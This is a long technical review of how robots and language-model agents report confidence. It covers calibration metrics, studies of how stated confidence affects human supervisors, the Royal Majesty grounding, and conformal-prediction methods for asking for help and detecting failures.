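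Yu and colleagues also separated the agent's confidence in what it saw from its confidence in its reasoning. Confidence in perception had the higher AUROC (0.79 against 0.71), but they checked perception against the actual scene and reasoning against whether the whole task succeeded. Task success is harder to predict because a sound plan can still fail, so the comparison does not show that the models' confidence is more reliable for perception than for reasoning.

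### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A good AUROC in Minecraft may only mean that the model is less confident about diamonds than about pigs.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured separately how well an agent's confidence ranks different tasks and how well it ranks attempts at the same task. The agent was a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, playing ALFWorld, a text-based household game. At each step it output its confidence that the attempt would succeed, and training rewarded it for a low Brier score. Hathidara tried four variants, each with an extra reward term that affected the spread of the confidence values.

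Training lowered the ECE from 42% to between 5% and 12%. Much of this drop came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts last longer. The untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%, and training reduced it to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always reported 5.7% would have an ECE close to zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

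The AUROC for the first three steps shows what else they learned:

| What the AUROC compares | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any successful attempt with any failed one | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Average confidence on different tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The agents got better at recognizing early which tasks they would fail, but not reliably better at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent always reported exactly 50% at the first step. After training, it distinguished somewhat between tasks in its first report.

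Hathidara found some improvement within tasks in a second text game, TextWorld. But over the first three steps, the trained agent's AUROC was only 0.51, while an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format scored 0.52. These results are very weak evidence that training taught the agent to recognize a failing attempt.

Timing is also a problem here. In ALFWorld, a score that falls by one at every step had an AUROC of 0.82 over whole runs, higher than the untrained agent's 0.74. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how much of a failure predictor's accuracy remains among runs of the same model on the same task.

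The same question applies to *EmbodiedMonitor*. Each model tried each task once, so the AUROC before the first action may mostly reflect the difference between easy gestures and long chores. The AUROC within a run avoids that problem, but part of it may come from timing, because progress reports are more accurate early on, when most of the models are also more confident. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested agents on long research tasks and found that stated confidence identified failures well at the end but was of limited use earlier.

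### Where does the number come from?

When DeepSeek reported "no change" with 99% confidence, it may have internally assessed that judgment, or it may have written 99% because that fitted the text so far, which already contained a 99% from the previous step. The outcomes alone can't show which process produced the number, since either could produce well-calibrated or badly calibrated numbers.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Gemma 3 27B as it answered trivia questions and rated its confidence. They replaced the model's internal activity just after a high-confidence answer with its activity from the same point after a low-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence answers did not have this effect.

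They also stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer while it wrote the number, which made little difference. The model seems to assess its answer as soon as it has written it, then retrieve that assessment when asked. The internal activity explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for the probabilities of the answer's words. At least for short factual answers, this is good evidence that the model doesn't just compose a suitable number when asked.

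However, the internal state may not estimate whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for their confidence and later let them either give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by up to 0.26 AUROC. The models' answer probabilities usually showed little or no such difference.

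This could happen simply because the model uses its confidence to make the choice. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the answer probabilities. What remained still predicted the choice but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. If robots work the same way, a report of 99% may be a better sign that the model will stand by its judgment than that the judgment is true.

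*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple predictors could estimate both stated confidence and actual accuracy from the internal activity of one small model, but the two estimates relied on almost unrelated patterns. The model therefore contained information about its accuracy that its stated confidence hardly reflected.

Even a real internal assessment may not be introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on something an outsider could not work out from the input, and the model must represent its internal states, not merely react to them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain value gets too high would meet the first condition but not the second. In the paper's tests, four models often mistook a misleading prompt for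 direct tampering with their internal activity.

The first condition is easier to test. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's internal activity, and others used the activity of a different model reading the same question. On questions that only one of the two models got right, classifiers using the model's own activity did modestly better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

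An engineer could run a similar test on a robot by giving its images and written history to a second model and asking how likely each of the first model's reports is to be right. If the second model ranked the reports as well as the robot's stated confidence did, that confidence would add nothing an outside observer couldn't work out. The engineer could also change the earlier confidence scores in the history from 99% to 60%, leaving the images and actions the same. If the next score fell too, the first model would be basing its confidence partly on its own earlier text.

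## How does a wrong confidence report mislead a supervisor?

A wrong confidence report can lead a supervisor to leave a failing robot alone, or to take over from a robot that would have succeeded. Suppose a failed delivery is a loss of 100, while a takeover, in which the supervisor drives the robot by hand, is a loss of 10 and always works. If the robot's chance of success is p, leaving it alone has an average loss of 100 × (1 − p). This is more than 10 when p is below 90%, so the supervisor should take over only then.

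| Report | Actual chance | Supervisor's choice | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 70% | Leaves the robot alone | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 95% | Takes over | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 99% | 91% | Leaves the robot alone | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | 85% | Takes over | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The report in the last row is 55 points too low, but it does no harm, because a supervisor who knew the actual chance would also have taken over. An error changes the decision only if the report and the actual chance are on opposite sides of the threshold. The ECE doesn't depend on the threshold, so the robot with the larger ECE may still do less harm by misleading its supervisor.

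With these costs, overconfidence can waste up to 90 per task and underconfidence at most 10, though needless takeovers add up if they are common. The threshold depends on the job. If a failure cost 1,000, the threshold would be 99%. A robot that reported 99.5% but succeeded 97% of the time would then waste 20 per task on average.

Assuming that a takeover always works is optimistic. If it works 80% of the time, the average loss from a takeover is 10 + 20 = 30, and the supervisor should step in only when the robot's chance of success is below 70%. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices who intervened while a robot explored sometimes did worse than the robot did alone. Yet novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, about the same as experts (6.8) and well above people with intermediate experience (4.2). Only 19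 people gave ratings, so these averages are rough.

The robot's reports may also affect how supervisors judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moves towards an AI's stated confidence. This worsens the calibration of people who are already overconfident but less confident than the AI. If the same happens with robots, an overconfident robot could make supervisors overrate both the robot and their own handling of a takeover.

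### Attention, late takeovers and ignored alarms

Supervisors often have other work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervising a real Spot robot outdoors have to follow its progress on a map while answering its alerts and checking the objects it has detected. Such a supervisor will reasonably spend less time watching a robot that reports 95% confidence than one that reports 60%.

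If the robot's reported 95% confidence is wrong, the supervisor may take over late. Suppose a supervisor who is already watching rescues 95% of failing deliveries, but one who first has to look up and work out what has happened rescues only 50%. For a delivery that would fail without help, this delay raises the expected cost of a takeover from 15 to 60.

Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, measured a shift of attention directly. Sixty people played the video game Snake while watching a small robot cross a map, and pressed a button if it entered certain squares. Half of them heard beforehand that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. In the first two of three trials, they concentrated more on the game than the others did, even around the times when the robot made a mistake. They had heard an explanation rather than a confidence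 report, and they couldn't take over, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shift would make a supervisor slower to intervene.

A supervisor can learn to ignore an underconfident robot's requests for help. Suppose the robot asks for help on 200 deliveries, of which only 10 would have failed. If answering a request costs 10 and a failed delivery costs 100, answering every request costs 2,000, while ignoring them all costs 1,000. Ignoring them is therefore cheaper, but the 10 deliveries still fail. The supervisor may also keep ignoring the requests after an engineer has made them more accurate.

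### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship was about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

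The autopilot steered a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the receiver's antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading since the last known point. Dead reckoning doesn't account for drift, and the wind and sea gradually pushed the ship off its route.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second, then showing "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' console, and the installer hadn't connected its external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software didn't check the mark, so the console that the officers relied on continued to show a detailed map with the ship on its route. The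 receiver was normally accurate to within 100 m, so the final error was about 300 times as large as the officers had reason to expect.

An automatic check failed too. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and would have sounded a loud alarm if they had differed by more than 200 m. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions were calculated from the same speed and compass readings and agreed almost exactly. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. Loran-C, an independent radio system, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been properly comparing the Loran-C and GPS positions.

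The map also influenced how the officers interpreted what they saw. The chief officer detected a buoy on radar where he expected one and did not check by sight which buoy it was. It was probably a different one, 15 miles from the buoy he expected. During the next watch, lookouts reported unexpected red lights, but the officer on duty did nothing. He never saw the second buoy on the route, yet he later told the captain that he had, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When a lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, he again did nothing.

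A depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero. The crew normally used that setting in port, where the alarm would otherwise sound continuously.

The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on automation, along with poor training and the design of the system. It suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have convinced them they no longer needed a second source. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that this kind of trust, which grows through uneventful use, is the most important case and that single-session studies can't detect it. Most of the experiments below lasted a single session.

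### Experiments with informative reports

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could drive it by hand or let it drive itself, and switch at any time. Before some tasks, the robot displayed a report such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The report was an outcome assessment based on 100 simulated runs for some participants and was chosen at random for others.

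Teams failed significantly less often with the informed reports than with no report. They also abandoned more tasks, perhaps because they learned from the report that a task was hard. Participants drove more when the report gave low confidence, and tended to do so whether or not it was accurate. This suggests that inaccurate reports could do harm, but Conlon and colleagues did not test whether people with random reports failed more often than people with none.

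*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an image classifier, one with a better source of confidence than the other. Eight research laboratory staff worked with them. Both versions labelled 80% of images correctly and asked for help when their confidence was low. One used the probability of its chosen label as its confidence. The other used a separate network trained to predict whether the label was right.

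| Per session of 50 images | Label probability | Learned self-assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels that the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Needless takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

A second round with eight more people had similar results. But the participants saw the confidence score only after they had decided whether to help, so the experiment shows the value of well-timed requests rather than how people interpret the score. The experiment also didn't involve a robot, and all the participants had experience with AI.

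In *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues showed people a robot's confidence as a number before they decided. A simulated scout robot told 61 students at a military school whether each building was safe, and in half of the missions it added a statement such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The robot was right 80% of the time and tended to be less confident when it was wrong.

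| | Without confidence | With confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the robot's advice | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Made the correct decision | 69% | 85.1% |

If a decision counts as correct when it matched the real danger, people without the confidence report were wrong nearly every time they overruled the robot. People with the report were right about 62% of the time when they overruled it, and they did better overall than the robot alone. The students also felt they understood the robot better, but fewer of them could identify which of its parts was faulty.

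All three experiments show the benefit of good reports. Showing the harm of a misleading report requires a different experiment, one that deliberately inflates or deflates the stated confidence.

### Experiments with inflated and deflated confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants in one experiment got no help judging the AI, while those in the other were told whether it was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and then did ten practice tasks with feedback.

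The table gives the rates of misuse (accepting wrong advice) and disuse (rejecting correct advice), and how much the AI improved people's accuracy.

| Warning and feedback | AI's average confidence | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 60% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| No | 70% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| No | 80% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Yes | 60% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
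| Yes | 70% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| Yes | 80% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

Without help, inflating or deflating the confidence by ten points cut the AI's benefit by about 40%, although its answers were equally good. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed its underconfidence. This is understandable, because they had only ten practice tasks without feedback. Even with feedback, an AI that is right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

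In a study by Li and colleagues, warning people that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated helped them notice the problem but didn't significantly improve their results. About three-quarters of them described the AI's calibration correctly after reading the warning. When the AI was overconfident, warned people accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. People who learned that the confidence was wrong also lost trust in the AI's answers, although its accuracy was the same. Each group had only 42 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

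A general warning that a robot might be wrong may do even less. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of people changed their minds when a robot giving random advice disagreed with them, even though they had been told that its abilities were limited and that it might be wrong.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested larger errors in confidence. An AI advised 184 people on 20 hard logic puzzles, labelling its confidence high, medium or low, and was right on half of them. The label fitted the answer on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong) and was reversed on seven. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted and by 2 points when it didn't.

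People who started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice given with low confidence far more often than they used it to correct themselves. Wrong advice given with high confidence misled some people, but those who started with the right answer kept it more often than they gave it up. Underconfidence can therefore do a lot of harm when a person's own answer is wrong.

Reversed confidence labels are a failure of discrimination as well as calibration, so this result provides little evidence about a robot whose reports are uniformly ten points too high. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) simulates a more gradual overconfidence, in which the gap between confidence and accuracy grows as confidence rises. Under its formula, answers with 65% confidence are right about 60% of the time on average, and answers with 95% confidence about 80%. With the costs at the start of this section, that pattern would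 be worse than a uniform ten-point error, because the error is largest in the high-confidence reports that lead a supervisor not to step in.

Unlike a photo or a puzzle, a robot also keeps moving while its supervisor decides, and the supervisor can watch it. These effects may therefore be larger or smaller with robots.

### What does "good confidence" mean?

Conlon and colleagues converted the robot's outcome score, which runs from −1 to 1, into five labels:

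| Label | Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very bad | Below −0.75 | The result will fall far short of expectations |
| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | The result will fall short |
| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | Exceeding and falling short are equally likely |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | The result will exceed expectations |
| Very good | Above 0.75 | The result will greatly exceed expectations |

If a supervisor should step in when the chance of success is below 90%, a robot's report of "good" doesn't help them decide whether to do so. The label is based on an outcome score, which is not a probability, so it doesn't correspond to any particular chance of success.

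The labels were more useful in the experiment because the penalties were different. Participants lost 5 points for a failure and 0.1 points for each move they drove themselves. If driving the whole way took about 30 moves and always worked, taking over was worthwhile only when the robot's chance of success was below about 40%. Participants drove more when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was one of the other three. Conlon and colleagues report no such difference among "fair", "good" and "very good", so participants may have treated the five labels as little more than two.

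Two supervisors can also read the same word differently. If one takes "likely" to mean 75% and the other 95%, the first will take over and the second won't. Fregosi and colleagues note that researchers' labels differ too, with some studies treating 75% as high confidence and others as medium. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues put a green border around every image that a model had classified with at least 80% confidence. A supervisor who requires 90% confidence would still need to check some of the green-bordered images.

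Numbers avoid this ambiguity, though their format still matters. Wang and colleagues cite a study of medical decisions in which people did better with percentages, such as 67%, than with frequencies, such as 2 out of 3. They also cite a survey which found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but express them to others in words. Bector and colleagues mention an experiment in which people's judgments depended on how a robot's uncertainty was displayed and on the robot's physical form.

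A number can also make a poor estimate look precise. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests testing whether people would better judge how much to trust an agent if they saw reliability figures from its past performance instead of its stated confidence.

### When people correct or ignore the reports

People don't always rely on stated confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with AI and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question mattered more, and increased appropriate switching by 12%. Warmsley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people's trust in an image classifier depended largely on its accuracy, and showing its confidence did not increase that trust.

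People can also notice overconfidence when the mistakes are easy to see. Harris and colleagues summarize experiments in which novices rated inaccurate but highly confident models as the least trustworthy. The novices still performed worst with those models, so distrust alone didn't help them find the errors.

Watching a robot can outweigh what people have heard about it. In Rosenthal and Carter's experiment, the explanation no longer affected people's attention by the third trial, after everyone had seen the robot move around two other maps.

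*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the strongest counter-evidence. In the study, 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right. Each answer gave the most common colour in a set of moving dots, along with the AI's confidence. The colours were actually equally common, so people could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. After each of 50 trials, they saw whether they had judged correctly.

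| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. They did about as well as people using the standard AI. Reversed confidence was much harder to adapt to, and 44% of the people in that group never learned to use it well.

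Li and Steyvers model this learning with the equation

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the accuracy a person expects. The person's general trust in the AI is b, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both values change in proportion to the person's surprise at the outcome. The average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so a typical person would read a report of 95% as 93%, almost at face value, but a report of 50% as 65%. Someone who meets an overconfident AI can correct for it by lowering b. Reversed confidence requires a negative w, which goes against what most people expect.

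The results show that people can correct for a consistent error when they get enough feedback, which participants in Li and colleagues' experiments did not get. But the conditions were favourable, because the AI was wrong half the time and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of its answers correctly.

A robot's supervisor usually sees too few outcomes to notice overconfidence easily. If a robot reports 95% confidence but succeeds 85% of the time, it will fail an average of 7.5 times in 50 deliveries, instead of 2.5. Underconfidence is even harder to notice, because a supervisor who takes over whenever the robot reports 80% confidence will never see that it would have succeeded 95% of the time.

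## How can a robot's reports be corrected, and how far can the correction be trusted?

Engineers can correct a robot's reports by comparing past reports with what happened, but the correction is reliable only while new runs resemble the past ones. The simplest method, Platt scaling, doesn't make the reports any better at separating good runs from bad ones. Engineers who need more than Platt scaling can train a second model to evaluate the first, have the robot update its estimated chance of success during the task, or have it list every action that remains plausible.

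### A second model that judges the first

In 2023, Cao and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first one was right. The first model estimates the robot's chance of success and predicts success if the chance is above 50%. The second estimates the chance that this prediction is correct, using four features:

- how far the current situation is from the most similar ones in the first model's training data
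- the first model's confidence in its prediction
- the cost so far, such as time, as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task that the robot has completed

The second model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. If the first model predicts success with 80% confidence, but the second gives that prediction only a 30% chance of being correct, the robot will probably fail.

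| Test | Model | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated maze | First | 9.2% | 0.916 |
| Simulated maze | Second | 0.7% | 0.939 |
| Sawyer arm | First | 24.4% | 0.774 |
| Sawyer arm | Second | 2.6% | 0.948 |

The two AUROCs aren't directly comparable, because the second model's AUROC measures how well it ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. Cao and colleagues leave combining the two models to future work, so the table doesn't show how well a supervisor with both could pick out failing runs.

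The second model also needs extra training data. When the team trained the first model on that data, its AUROC rose to 0.985 in the maze and 0.886 on the Sawyer arm. Its ECE fell only to 3.9% and 17.1%, so the second model's main advantage was calibration.

Removing the first model's confidence from the second model's inputs made little difference, and the AUROC on the Sawyer arm was still 0.941. The most useful single feature was the share of the task completed, with an AUROC of 0.754 by itself. This is probably because outcomes are easier to predict near the end of a task, when a warning is less useful.

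The Sawyer data covered only normal running and a failing camera, so the test can't show how the second model would handle a new kind of fault. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) gives a reason for caution. On a real robot, its second model classified the type of failure with 54% accuracy for tasks it had trained on and 22% for new ones, where random guessing would give 20%.

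### Reassessing during the task

A forecast from before departure can go out of date on the way. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, let a robot repeat its outcome assessment during the task. The simulations are slow, so the robot repeats them only when its observations no longer fit its predictions. It measures the fit with the surprise index, which is the total probability of everything the model considered less likely than what the robot observed:

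SI(e) = Σ p(i), over all outcomes i with p(i) < p(e)

For example, the model might predict how many craters the robot should see from its current position:

| Craters in view | Predicted probability | Surprise index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1% | 0 |

A low index means a large surprise. The robot reassesses its chances when the index falls below 0.05, so it would reassess after seeing three craters but not after seeing two.

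In the simulated test, the robot chose one of three places to deliver cargo, on a map with craters that could break the robot. When the obstacles moved without warning, a robot that reassessed its chances made significantly more deliveries in 100 attempts than one that assessed them only at the start. When nothing moved, the two did equally well. This is evidence that reassessment helped the robot choose better destinations, but not that a reported 80% chance of success was accurate.

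Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tried the method on a real wheeled robot, with the robot's position as the observation. The average index was 0.91 when the robot's model included the sandbags in its path, 0.60 when the model left them out, and 0.26 when an unexpected box blocked the way. In simulation, checking the index took 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment took 46 seconds.

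False triggers are therefore wasteful. If the model predicted the spread of the robot's positions exactly, the index for one coordinate would average 0.5, and about 3 checks in 60 would trigger a needless reassessment. The real robot's average of 0.91 suggests its model predicted far more spread than there was. This underconfidence prevents false triggers, but it can also make the robot miss small problems.

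Like the comparison of two position filters, this check needs no ground truth, but the reassessment relies on the same model as the original forecast. The robot could account for the box only because its camera recognized a tag on it and the software added a matching obstacle to the simulator. Conlon and colleagues also judged the accuracy of the triggered assessments by comparing them with assessments repeated constantly in the same simulator, so any simulator error would affect both.

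They then ran ten demonstrations with one author as supervisor. The robot stopped at a box and reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor drove it around the box. It then reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself. A supervisor who was watching would probably have helped the stopped robot even without the report, so the demonstrations show that the system works but not that the reports improve decisions.

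### Conformal prediction with nine past cases

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a kitchen robot gives each possible next action a confidence. An engineer takes nine past instructions and looks up the confidence that the robot gave to the correct action each time: 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. To get a set that contains the correct action 80% of the time, the engineer:

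1. Subtracts each confidence from 100%, which gives error scores of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55, 70 and 90.
2. Multiplies the number of cases plus one by the target, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, and takes the eighth-smallest score, 70.
3. Keeps every action in a new case that has a confidence of at least 100 − 70 = 30%.

This works because the score of a new instruction of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions, from smallest to largest. In eight of those positions, its score is no higher than 70, so the correct action is in the set. The robot's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, but the ten cases must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely.

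With nine scores, a 95% target would require the tenth-smallest, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every action. Using the ninth-smallest instead would guarantee only 90%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, skips the "plus one" correction, so it treats its error rate as approximate.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the system keeps those above a threshold set by conformal prediction. The robot carries out the option if only one remains, and asks a person to choose if several do.

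With the 30% threshold above, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave would ask which one if it gave the plastic bowl 48% and the metal bowl 37%. If it gave the plastic bowl 88%, it would go ahead.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%:

| | Plans correct | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes the most probable option | 62% | 51% | Never |
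| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

KnowNo met the target for plans but not for completed tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that chooses the right object and then drops it. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that people answer the robot's requests correctly. If they answered 10% of the requests wrongly, the share of correct plans would fall by up to 6.7 percentage points.

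The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the robot then asks for help more often. A robot that always asked about every option would meet any target. With GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, 87% of plans were still correct, but the robot needed help with 86% of tasks.

Longer tasks need a stricter threshold. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole plan is right only 59% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each past task as one case and use the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct action in that task. In a multi-step test of sorting toy food, 76% of the plans were correct against a target of 75%, but the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of the runs.

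Later work tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a small language model to score wrong actions below the threshold. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the model asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. It planned 50% of missions without any help, up from 41%.

A robot can have good coverage and still fail to recognize unclear instructions. *AmbiK* (2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, with one ambiguous task and one clear task in each pair. Three conformal methods, tested with several language models, generally did poorly at detecting the ambiguity.

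### What a 90% guarantee covers

The basic guarantee holds on average over new cases and over the calibration sets the engineer could have drawn. With nine cases and an 80% target, about one calibration set in ten gives a threshold whose true coverage is below 63%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and aimed above their target so that the true coverage would reach it with 99% probability. For an 85% target, this means aiming for roughly 89%.

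Even with a perfect threshold, the guarantee doesn't apply to each situation separately. The table gives invented results for a kitchen robot whose sets contain the correct action 90% of the time:

| Setting | Instructions | Correct action in the set | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal light | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| Dim light | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A supervisor who relied on the 90% figure in dim light would expect 10 errors in 100 instructions, but there would be 40. An engineer could calibrate a separate threshold for dim light, if the robot can tell when the light is dim and there are enough past cases.

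The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the tasks where the robot acts without asking, which nobody checks. In the office kitchen, KnowNo acted alone on 33% of the tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong. The published totals don't rule out that every wrong plan came from a task where it acted alone, in which case 39% of the plans for those tasks would have been wrong.

Failure alarms have a different guarantee, which limits false alarms. *SAFE* (2025) estimates a robot policy's risk of failure from its internal features and uses conformal prediction on successful runs alone to set an alarm threshold. At a 10% setting, the alarm should go off in at most 10% of successful runs. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use the same kind of threshold to stop runs early.

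*SAFE* describes an alarm at this setting as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" of 90%, which could be misread as meaning that 90% of alarms are correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs succeed, and the alarm goes off in 90 of those and in 60 of the 100 failures. Then only 60 of the 150 alarms, or 40%, are correct. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, so an alarm that went off at random in 10% of runs would satisfy it.

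### When the environment changes

If half of the kitchen robot's instructions, instead of a tenth, came in dim light, its coverage would fall from 90% to 77%, even though the robot and its threshold had stayed the same. If all of them came in dim light, coverage would be 60%.

Small changes can break the guarantee's assumptions. *INSIGHT* (2025), which tests when robots should ask for help, treats new object positions and orientations as a change of setting. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing how a language model runs can break the calibration, even if the model and the tasks stay the same.

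Coverage doesn't always fall in a new environment. Wang and colleagues calibrated their planner in one grid world and tested it on 80 missions in another with different objects and a different layout. Coverage was 98.1%, above the 95% target. But the kinds of task were the same, so this is weak evidence about larger changes.

One remedy is to calibrate for conditions the robot can measure. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) proposes a planner that observes a quantity such as traffic density, generates synthetic data for that density and calibrates on it, with a margin for errors in the synthetic data. Engineers have to know in advance which quantity matters, so the method wouldn't help if they measured traffic density and the change was ice on the road.

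Another remedy is to disturb the calibration runs deliberately. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs used to train and calibrate a failure detector like the one in *SAFE*. They then tested it under changed conditions and measured its F1 score, which rewards catching failures and avoiding false alarms. The table gives the average over nine alarm thresholds for two policies on a real arm:

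| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original *SAFE* method | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| With disturbed runs | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The disturbed runs helped with both policies. With π0, however, raising an alarm on every run would have scored better than either detector, because more than half of the runs failed. The improvement over *SAFE* therefore doesn't show that the π0 detector was useful, though some individual thresholds may have done better than the average.

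### What to do with a warning

Even an accurate warning is useful only if intervening improves the result. A human takeover has drawbacks, and an automatic intervention can turn a success into a failure.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this with software agents, which can restart a task from any step. They took 1,864 runs on three sets of tasks and restarted each from every step except the last, with four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect on the goal, a critique, a next action from a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 new endings.

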